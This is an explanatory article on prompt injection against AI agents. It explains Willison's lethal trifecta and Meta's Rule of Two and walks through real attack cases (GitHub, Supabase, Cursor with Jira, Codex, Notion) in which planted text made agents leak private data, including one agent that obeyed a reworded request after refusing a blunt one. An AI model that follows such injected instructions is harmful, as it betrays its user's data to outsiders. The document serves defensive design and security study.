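# The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two: limiting what an AI agent may combine

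## How untrusted text can take over an AI agent

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are rules about what an AI agent may combine. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to read a mailbox, run code or fetch a web page. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned that an outsider can make an agent leak its user's data if the agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A few months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule that allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three similar properties.

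Both rules exist because language models have a weakness that nobody has fully fixed. A model will sometimes follow instructions that appear anywhere in its input, including in a web page or an email that a stranger wrote. How much harm the stranger can do depends on what the agent can access and do.

### How an agent works

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Willison settled on this definition after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter.

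The loop is necessary because the model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, sets out the steps. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the task needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the end of the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

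A model can act only through conventional software, which can refuse its requests. The results come back to the model as text, often before any person has seen them. When a Claude model searches the web, for example, Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results to the model, which may search several times before the developer's program receives a reply.

All this text sits in the context window, the single sequence that the model reads each time it writes something. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the tool results, images and documents received so far. The newest Claude models accept up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a single request can include 600 images or PDF pages,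 so the window can hold text by many different authors.

A session is one run of the agent with a single context window, which starts empty. A web page the agent fetched in its first step is normally still in the window when the agent makes its last tool call, so a hostile sentence on that page can affect later work that seems unrelated to the page. Meta therefore counts an agent's properties per session rather than per step.

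The tools can come from anywhere. Developers used to write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI application with an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic released in November 2024, replaced those connections with a common format. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to the USB-C plug. A company writes one MCP server for its product, and any compatible assistant can use it. Anyone can write a server, and thousands exist.

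MCP does keep the servers apart from one another. According to the official Model Context Protocol documentation, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the application that the user runs, which the documentation calls the host, keeps the full conversation and combines what the servers return. The separation therefore ends before the text reaches the model: a private email from one server and a public comment from another can lie side by side in the same context window. (MCP now treats each request as self-contained, so "session" here always means the agent's run and never a connection to a server.)

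### Who wrote which sentence

Suppose a user named Ruth asks her assistant to summarise a web page about a coastal walk. The assistant can fetch web pages, and it can also read and send her email. It fetches the page, and the software adds the page's text to the model's context window. The page's author has included a paragraph, invisible on an ordinary screen, that asks AI assistants to find a certain message in the reader's mailbox and forward it. If the model does so, this is a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads as data.

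The window now contains two requests in plain English, one from Ruth and one from a stranger. The words alone don't show who wrote which, since a stranger can write anything that a user can. As Willison puts it, everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

The software around the model does record the difference, using markers called role tags to label each stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, a tool's or the model's own. Companies train their models to treat text from tools as information, never as a command. The hidden paragraph would be harmless if models relied on the tags.

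Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role tags determine which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They built probes, simple classifiers that estimate the assigned role from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that only the tags could account for any difference. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and tagged them as tool output. The style of the text outweighed the tag, as the probes gave an average probability of 76 to 88% across four models that the messages were user text, and no more than 20% that they were tool output.

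The same measurement also predicted how an agent would behave. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent send out a file by placing a command in a web page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command measured lowest as user text, and 70% when it measured highest. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it is unknown whether the largest commercial models sort text the same way.

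Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this failure attribution confusion. On their account, a secure agent would take only actions that trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. They add an exception for when a user tells the agent to follow a document such as a recipe, whose instructions then carry the user's authority within the scope of that task. This exception explains much of the difficulty. A model that ignored every instruction in every document would be safer but much less useful. The agent therefore has to determine whose wishes a sentence expresses, which it cannot do from the sentence alone.

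Ruth's assistant will not necessarily send the message. Models can behave differently from run to run, so a page that fails once may succeed the next time. Newer models also resist blunt commands better than older ones did, but attackers have adapted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. The planted text may look like routine office correspondence and give a plausible reason for its request.

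### Prompt injection is not jailbreaking

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. In both attacks, a program mixes trusted and untrusted text. But the comparison can mislead, because programmers have a proper cure for SQL injection, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. They use parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate, so the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command.

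A language model offers no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C regards role tags, special training and similar measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. That goes a little further than the evidence, which concerns today's models. Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open problem for model design and training. Nobody has shown that it is impossible, but agents deployed now have to work without it.

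Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection, but it is a different attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its maker's rules, for example by getting it to explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Usage varies in borderline cases, and Ye and colleagues also count a user's chat message that imitates a system prompt as prompt injection.

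Willison (2024) devoted a post to the distinction because developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to dismiss it as the model maker's problem, when it is also a problem for any developer whose product reads other people's text. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of data theft against many commercial products. Willison's list runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server in mid-2025.

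### Borrowed permissions

If Ruth's assistant had no tools, the hidden paragraph could at worst spoil her summary. With tools, the assistant opens her mailbox under her account. The mail service receives a valid request from that account, so the stranger does not need her password.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, the deputy, that overwrote a computer company's billing records because a user who had no access to that file named it as the destination for debugging output. Hardy's remedy was to make the user hand over the permission along with the file, so that the compiler would never use its own authority for a user's request. That works for a program with a fixed place for each input. David C prefers the phrase "inherently confusable deputy" for language models, because they have no reliable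 way to keep requests from different sources apart.

He concludes that one should estimate the damage by assuming the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and taking the worst outcome. He also cites a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. Ruth would never give the author of a walking page access to her mail, so by this principle her assistant should lose that access as soon as the page enters its context window.

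Ordinary access control does not produce that result by itself, because it checks which account is acting and not where the idea for the action came from. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not authorise everything the agent might do there. It also says that retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as its user's instructions can.

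### Resisting the attack or limiting the damage

A builder can try to make the model resist injected instructions. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and runs automated scanners that look for injections. These measures help, and the model refused in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of.

It is less certain how far resistance can improve. Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, so a new one may get through. They also argue that making models more suspicious has a drawback, because a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspect will treat its user's requests the same way. Filters that inspect incoming text have trouble too. OpenAI compares their task to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt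 injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). An attacker can keep rewording the message and may need only one success to steal the data.

The alternative is to accept that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person and to limit what it can then do. OpenAI compares this to managing a customer support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will successfully lie to the worker, so the company trains its staff but also uses software to cap refunds, however persuasive the customer is. Ruth's assistant could be limited in a similar way. The software could block access to her mailbox in any session that has read a web page, or hold each message until she approves it. The tool call would then fail even if the model followed the hidden paragraph exactly. The limit would also block some things she might have wanted, such as having the summary emailed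 to a friend without having to approve it.

Most companies both train their models to resist prompt injection and limit in software what their agents can do. They should, since a model that resists more attacks leaves fewer for the limits to stop. But training only makes a successful attack less likely, while a software limit that covers every route to the harm works regardless of the model's judgement. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two are attempts to define which limits are enough. Meta presents the Rule of Two as provisional, for use until research allows models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

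## The lethal trifecta: three properties that let an agent leak data

Willison published his warning on 16 June 2025, in a blog post for people who use language models with tools. He asked them to watch for three properties:

- access to private data, which is one of the commonest reasons for giving an agent tools at all
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
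- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

An attacker, he wrote, can "easily trick" an agent that has all three into looking up private data and sending it to the attacker.

People who heard the term "prompt injection" tended to guess at its meaning, and many guessed wrong. Willison explained in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that the name "lethal trifecta" is deliberately impossible to guess, so people might look it up.

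The warning is based on leaks that Willison had collected from 17 products and features. He notes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. They usually did so by blocking the route by which the data left. GitLab did this in May 2025, after a researcher got its chatbot to leak code from a private project. Its software now accepts only links and images that point to trusted sites. Every leak involved the same three properties, and removing one of them stopped the reported attack.

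That record is better evidence for the repair than for the claim that these attacks succeed "easily". A list of successful leaks can't show how often agents with all three properties withstand an attack, because it leaves out failed attacks. Most of the leaks were demonstrations by researchers, and in September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

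### The path of a leak

Such a leak takes three steps. First, text from an attacker enters the context window. Next, the model follows instructions in it and gathers private data, or uses private data already in the window. Finally, the model writes something that the surrounding software transmits, such as an email or a web request, and the data reaches the attacker.

*Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a real case from the spring of 2026. A user asks Codex for Everything, an OpenAI agent for office work and programming, to sort through some emails. One email comes from an outsider and contains planted instructions, which the user doesn't see because Codex doesn't display the messages it reviews. Codex already has access to the private data in the other emails. It writes an answer that includes an image, and when the app tries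 to load the image, the request sends the text of those emails to a form the attacker owns. The user does nothing after the first request. In the demonstration, the stolen messages included legal correspondence and financial plans. PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI, which has fixed it.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a similar leak from an email app. When asked to summarise recent mail, the app sent out the contents of dozens of other messages. Willison (2026) explains that Superhuman's software allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms. The company quickly fixed the flaw.

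The chance of a leak along this path is a product of three numbers:

P(leak) = a × b × c

Here a is the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, b is the chance that the model then follows its instructions to gather private data, and c is the chance that the data then reaches the attacker. Training a model to resist injections lowers b. Keeping out all untrusted content makes a zero, withholding all private data makes b zero, and closing every outbound channel makes c zero. If any one of them is zero, the product is zero, even if the model follows every injected instruction it receives. This is why Willison says that removing any one property is enough to prevent the attack. The removal has to be complete, though, because a single forgotten outbound channel can leave c above zero.

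### How much each property covers

Each property covers more than most people would expect. Private data, for example, includes what the user has told the chatbot. Willison counts the earlier part of a chat as private data, and some chatbots also store memories of past conversations. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the ordinary Claude chat, which had such memories and a tool for fetching web pages. Paul built a website that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the pages it chose to visit. The attack didn't need access to the user's email or files. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

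Whether content is untrusted depends on who could have written it, wherever it is stored. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it. A PDF in a company's workspace can contain white text on a white background, as Abi Raghuram showed with the note-taking app Notion in September 2025. Support requests and sales enquiries often pass automatically into internal databases, where they look like the company's own records. Images can also be untrusted content, because models can read the text in them.

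An outbound channel can be something that doesn't look like a message. An agent can write a link whose address contains the data, and the data leaks when the user clicks on it. This was one of the routes in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An agent can also leak data by posting a public comment or adding a row to a database table that the attacker can read.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, treats access to private data and external communication as capabilities, and exposure to untrusted content as the way an attack arrives. A user can identify the capabilities from a list of tools. Exposure is harder to check because it depends on who can write to each source the tools read. For example, a calendar tool brings in text from outsiders only once the calendar accepts invitations from strangers.

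A single tool can also supply several properties. Reading email gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, and GitHub's MCP server supplied all three properties.

### Removing each property from an email assistant

Willison's usual example is Marvin, an imaginary assistant that can search, forward and delete its owner's email. He asks what would happen if a stranger emailed Marvin and told it to forward any password-reset messages and then delete the evidence. Email access alone gives Marvin all three properties.

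Ruth could close the outbound channel. Marvin would still read and summarise her mail, but it couldn't send anything, and the app would show its answers as plain text without links or images. The stranger's email might still get Marvin to retrieve the password-reset messages, but they would appear only on Ruth's screen. She would have to send her replies herself, which is a modest loss. Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the three properties to remove. Any exception needs care, because even letting Marvin write only to Ruth could leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had that kind of permission in May 2026 and could still leak files, because the messages it sent to its user could load images from outside.

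Ruth could instead withhold private data by giving Marvin a separate mailbox, such as one for enquiries to a walking club she runs. Marvin could then read and answer strangers' messages freely, and no injection could reach her password resets. But the enquiries may contain other people's names and phone numbers. To remove Marvin's access to private data entirely, Ruth would have to make it handle each enquiry in its own session, with no memories and no way to look up the others. That could work for the walking club, but it wouldn't give her the assistant she wanted for her main inbox.

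Exposure to untrusted content is the hardest property to remove from an email assistant, because an inbox receives what other people write. Marvin could read only Ruth's sent mail, after software had removed the replies she quoted. It could then remind her, or the people she wrote to, of what she had promised. Letting it also read mail from known senders would expose it to untrusted content again, since a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account.

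### What the rule does and does not claim

According to the rule, an attacker can't steal data along this path if any one of the three properties is missing. An attack may still fail when all three are present.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success if the agent took a specified harmful action, which was not always a leak, and, in nearly every scenario, gave no sign of it in its final answer. The contestants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers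 usually know less, but they can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 independent attempts.

A slightly newer model resisted attack in a less formal test. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes inviting readers of the programmers' forum to email an agent and try to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days, 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and none of them got the secret. By June, the agent had received 6,000 emails and still had not leaked it, according to Willison (2026).

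If those 6,000 emails had been independent attempts of typical quality, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.05%. But the agent saw so many attacks that it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. It also began to skip messages, so Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An agent that receives one planted email among hundreds of ordinary ones gets no such hint. Most of the attacks were also single messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison accepts that training has made injections much harder to carry out, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The competition results support his advice, since even the most resistant model sometimes failed.

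Data can also leak without an attack. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks that they could complete without disclosing certain private facts. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to update an engineering manager on some job applicants. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included a background-check note about one applicant's past criminal offence, which the manager had no right to see.

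The share of tasks with at least one such disclosure ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. The agents guarded conspicuous secrets better, leaking on average 17.1% of the credit-card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences. These figures greatly overstate how often agents leak in ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. But they do show that private data and an outbound channel are enough for an agent to leak by mistake. Keeping out untrusted content would not have protected the job applicant, although it would have blocked an attacker.

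The rule also covers only data theft. Willison acknowledges this and warns that malicious instructions alone may cause trouble if an agent's tools can do damage without leaking anything. If Ruth closed Marvin's outbound channel and changed nothing else, a stranger could still get Marvin to delete her mail.

### Who has to avoid the combination

In most of the leaks on Willison's list, one company controlled the whole product and could close the outbound channel for everybody. That remedy isn't available when users assemble an agent from other people's tools, as MCP encourages them to do. The company that makes a mail tool can't know that a user has also connected a web browser. Willison therefore tells users that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the combination. The safer designs in two research papers he had recently praised help developers who build an application, but not users who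 combine finished tools.

Some vendors also place the responsibility on users. When the security company Zenity Labs showed in 2025 that a planted support ticket could make the coding agent Cursor leak a credential, Cursor replied that users should review each MCP server before installing it and use only those that access trusted content.

This is a lot to ask of Ruth, who would have to work out which properties each tool has, including the less obvious outbound channels, and do it again whenever she connected another. Two months after the post, Willison said he didn't think it was reasonable to expect this of end users.

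His claim that vendors can do nothing for people who mix tools is also too strong. The maker of a single tool can't see the combination, but the application that runs the agent handles every tool call and could block the one that sends data out. OpenAI moved in this direction in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. Willison welcomed it because it appears to use fixed rules, not an AI model, to decide what to allow. He added that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Users who leave it off still have to watch for the combination themselves.

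## How separately harmless tools add up to a leak

An agent can leak private data even if its user checks each tool before connecting it and every tool passes. Suppose Ruth gives her assistant one tool that reads pages from a few walking sites, another that reads the files on her laptop, and a third that posts to her club's public noticeboard. The page reader can't open her files, the file reader can't send anything, and the noticeboard tool publishes only what the agent gives it. But with all three connected, a comment planted on a walking site could lead the agent to post her bank statement on the noticeboard.

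The trifecta is therefore a property of the whole set of tools an agent can use in one session. None of the tools has to be malicious or faulty. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, point out that scanners for malicious MCP servers can't detect this danger, because every server involved may be working as intended.

### When one server supplies everything

Willison (2025) observes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that most trifecta attacks through MCP depend on a user combining several servers. In two cases from 2025, a single server was enough, but the danger still came from the combination of things the server could do.

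The first case involved GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on an account the researchers had set up for the test. The user connected GitHub's official MCP server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. One of those issues contained an attacker's instructions. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4, read the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

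Reading issues exposed the agent to untrusted content, reading the other repositories gave it access to private data, and opening a pull request gave it a way to send that data out. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

Because all the tools had worked correctly, Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching its server. Its main advice was to let an agent work with only one repository per session. An agent limited to the public repository would have had no private repository to leak, and an agent limited to a private one would not have seen the stranger's issue. The version of this rule that Invariant Labs published for its own security software covers only GitHub repositories, so it would not protect private files that the agent reads with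 another tool.

The conclusion about GitHub was also a little too strong. A company whose server supplies all three properties can remove one of them, at least for people who use that server by itself. GitHub (2025) took a step towards this in August, when it announced that its server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other credentials. This blocks one common kind of leak, but the check wouldn't catch other private information, such as salaries.

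GitHub (2025) followed in December with an optional lockdown mode. In public repositories, it withholds text by anyone who lacks permission to change the code, so a request to read a stranger's issue returns an error. This would have stopped the attack in the demonstration. The server also now removes hidden text by default, but instructions in plain view still get through. Lockdown mode has a drawback, since hearing from strangers is a large part of why projects have public issue trackers. When someone proposed a similar filter earlier that year, DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called it "interesting but crude" for this reason.

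The second case, in July 2025, involved Supabase, a company that provides databases for apps. The security firm General Analysis imagined a developer whose database held customers' support tickets and a table of secret tokens for connecting to other services. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. An attacker has filed one of them as a customer and planted instructions in it. The agent follows the instructions, reads the secret tokens and adds them to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

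Here the agent needed only the ability to run database commands. Reading the tickets brought in untrusted content, reading the tokens gave access to private data, and adding a row opened an outbound channel. The database's rules about which rows each account could see would have stopped a customer from reading the tokens directly. But the agent's account was exempt from those rules, so the attacker could use its permissions.

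Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company had already tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of real customers) and to use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. Supabase repeats this advice in its current documentation.

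The advice is sound but hard for some of Supabase's customers to follow. The company acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

Supabase also recommended a read-only setting. Willison notes that this removes the outbound channel, because the agent can no longer add a message to the ticket. That is true of the Supabase server by itself, but Cursor can also make web requests, so a session that connects Cursor to a read-only database could still have all three properties.

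### A leak through three products

A month later, a leak from Cursor showed how widely the properties can be spread. Many companies answer customers' emails with Zendesk and track their own work in Atlassian's Jira. They often link the two, so that an email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira ticket. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes what can happen when a developer asks Cursor to deal with such a ticket.

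The agent read the ticket through a Jira MCP server, searched the developer's code, found a login token and sent it out. It had refused an earlier version of the ticket that openly asked for keys, but it followed a reworded version. In a second test, the agent found dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in a folder outside the project, even though the External-File Protection setting was on. The researcher had switched off automatic running for that test, so Cursor waited for approval before sending them.

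Zendesk supplied the untrusted content, although the developer had never connected it to the agent. Cursor's own tools could read the private files and send data out in a web request. The agent could also send data out through the Jira server by posting the stolen token as a comment on the ticket. If the company had linked Jira and Zendesk in both directions, that comment could travel back to the customer.

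Cursor's advice to connect only servers that access trusted content is hard to apply here. A developer would reasonably trust the company's own work tracker, and a Jira server's name and description don't show that strangers can create tickets by email. Cursor also recommended listing sensitive files in an ignore file, which Zenity Labs considers worth doing but not a guaranteed safeguard.

Automated checks can make the same mistake. After the GitHub case, Invariant Labs recommended a scanner called MCP-Scan. Its later versions label each tool by whether it brings in untrusted content, reads private data or can send data out, then look for sets of tools that together do all three. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) acknowledges that MCP-Scan would have missed this attack because it examined only the servers that users had installed, and the file and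 web tools were built into Cursor. Snyk has since added an option to include built-in tools.

Cato Networks (2025) had demonstrated a similar leak through Atlassian's own MCP server in June 2025. An outsider could file a support ticket, wait for an employee to process it with an agent, and receive internal data through the same ticket. Atlassian describes using MCP as the customer's choice. It recommends giving an agent as little access as possible, having a person approve any change, vetting the source of every tool, and logging what the agent does. Minimal access and human approval could each have stopped the leak. Vetting the tools would not have helped, because they were all legitimate.

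Several tools may also supply the same property, so turning off one of them may not remove it. In August 2026, PromptArmor reported that Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, could leak Jira tickets and internal documents through a tool that retrieves web addresses. The attack worked even if a company had disabled web search organisation-wide. PromptArmor had told Atlassian about the flaw in May, but Atlassian had not fixed it when the report came out.

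Notion had a similar weakness in September 2025. Its search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms, so an agent could put stolen data into an address and submit it as a search. Willison suggested removing that feature but noted that Notion's connections to GitHub, Gmail and Jira might provide other ways to send data out. Notion left users to decide which of those connections to enable.

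### Counting the possible combinations

Zhao and colleagues measured how common the capabilities behind such leaks are. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools in total, from three public listings. They used a language model to classify, from each tool's description, whether the tool could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three people checked the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote. This first stage flagged 5,666 tools.

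A description may promise more than a tool can do, so Zhao and colleagues then ran the flagged tools in Cursor. Where possible, they used marked test data that they could trace, such as a fake secret. The three reviewers also checked the results of these runs. In the end, the researchers confirmed that 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, had at least one of the properties in practice:

| What the tool can do | Tools that do only this | All tools that do this |
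|---|---:|---:|
| Bring in outside text | 472 | 487 |
| Read private data | 391 | 406 |
| Send data out | 180 | 190 |

Of the confirmed tools, 1,043 had a single property, 17 had two, and only 2 had all three. Someone who checked each of the 12,230 tools separately for the trifecta would therefore have found it in 2 of them.

The picture changes when the tools work together. Any tool that brings in outside text can be combined with any tool that reads private data and any tool that sends data out. Counting only the tools with a single property, the number of possible combinations is

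472 × 391 × 180 = 33,219,360

Each of these 33 million combinations has all three properties, although none of its tools has more than one.

People usually install whole servers, so the counts by server also matter. Zhao and colleagues found confirmed tools on 370 servers, 27.2% of the total (their detailed breakdown adds up to 368). They counted 128 servers that could bring in outside text, 155 that could read private data, 96 that could send data out, and only 2 that could do all three. The last figure is probably too low, even by their own definitions. In one of their tests a Gmail server brought in the attacker's message, in another it sent the stolen data out, and they count reading someone's email as access to private data.

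The risk grows quickly as a user adds servers. If each server is picked independently and at random from the census, a single server has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of having all three properties. The chance that a set of servers has all three between them is about 1% for three servers, 21% for ten and 60% for twenty.

These percentages don't estimate how many people are at risk, because they assume that tools are chosen at random. Users pick tools that suit their work, and someone who handles customer enquiries may need all three properties from the start. The calculation also leaves out tools built into the agent, which supplied two of the properties in the Cursor case. The 33 million figure doesn't estimate how many people are at risk either, since it counts combinations that someone could install, whether or not anyone has.

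The census also missed many tools. It covered only servers packaged to run with one of two common launch commands. About 30% of the servers needed an account or credential that Zhao and colleagues could not easily obtain, and others were complicated to set up or did not run reliably. The count of 1,062 confirmed tools is therefore best read as a minimum for the servers they collected.

Those servers date from 2025, and MCP has grown considerably since then. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that a scan had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers by May 2026. In July 2026, Padilla identified 640 working servers on the open internet and tested 414 of them for security flaws such as missing login checks. The study did not count the three properties, so it can't update the figures from Zhao and colleagues.

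Padilla did find, though, that the 640 servers included 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer without any access controls. Zhao and colleagues use a command tool as their example of a single tool with all three properties, because it can download a page, read a file and send the file elsewhere. How much private data such a tool exposes depends on the computer it runs on. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one survey had disappeared three days later, which suggests that any census of MCP servers will go out of date quickly.

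### How often a combination leaks

To measure how often such combinations leak in practice, Zhao and colleagues tested ten sets of tools from mostly popular servers. They assembled nine by randomly pairing tools from different servers and took the tenth from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each set, they planted instructions in a web page or message, then made a routine request that led the agent to read it. They ran each test ten times in Cursor, with its default choice of model and no human approval.

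Nine of the ten sets leaked at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most vulnerable set combined a web page reader, a file reader and a Gmail tool, and it leaked in 8 of its 10 attempts. The set that never leaked combined a web scraper, a project planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was unlikely to use such unrelated tools together. If so, the combinations most useful for ordinary work, such as reading a file and then emailing it, may also be the easiest to exploit.

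The researchers then tested that most vulnerable set of tools with other models and apps, using three differently worded attacks. The model made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75. The app sometimes mattered too. GPT-4.1 leaked the data in 9 of 15 attempts in OpenAI's Codex, but in none of the 15 attempts in each of two other apps.

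These results don't show that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 can safely have all three properties. Even if the attempts were independent, 75 failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 4% (with 95% confidence). The researchers also used the same three wordings throughout, but a real attacker could keep revising the message.

In other ways, the tests made the attacks easier than usual. Zhao and colleagues wrote the planted instructions for the tools they had connected, while an outsider would often have to guess which tools a victim uses. They also turned off human approval, though this is common. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let their agent run without asking for approval.

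### Checking the whole set

To protect one user, an application that knows which properties each tool has can check whether the tools in a session have all three between them, without examining 33 million combinations. An agent with 20 tools needs 20 labels, even though the tools could form 1,140 groups of three. The tools' makers could supply the labels, or a model could assign them by reading the tools' descriptions. In the first stage of the census, the model found 98% of the properties that the human reviewers identified, and 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct. Most of its errors were therefore false alarms, which are safer here than missed properties.

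A label supplied with a tool can't settle whether the tool brings in untrusted content, though. The same Jira server may show one company only tickets written by its own staff, and show another company emails from anyone. Someone who knows the company's systems has to check which is true, and check again whenever a colleague links a new source.

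## Meta's Rule of Two for agents

Meta's Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, covers data theft and harms that the lethal trifecta leaves out, such as deleting files. It also includes guidance for developers whose agents need all three properties.

Meta defines the three properties as follows:

- [A]: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B]: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
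- [C]: the agent can change state or communicate externally

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of the three properties within one session. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. Meta's category [B] covers company secrets, source code and the settings of production systems, as well as users' private data.

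If a task needs all three properties and can't be split between sessions, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Meta doesn't define "reliable". It hopes that other AI models can eventually do the checking, especially for background tasks where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. But the checking model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, the weakness that made the rule necessary.

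The rule applies only until models can reliably refuse prompt injection, but Meta gives no test for deciding when they can. The evidence at the time supported Meta's caution. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses the rule alongside *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, revising their attacks as they went. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority of the 12 were originally reported to let almost no attacks through.

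Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An attacker could still plant false information in an agent's answer. The rule also does not address hallucinations, spam, an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. Meta describes it as a supplement to older security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

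### Email-Bot in three configurations

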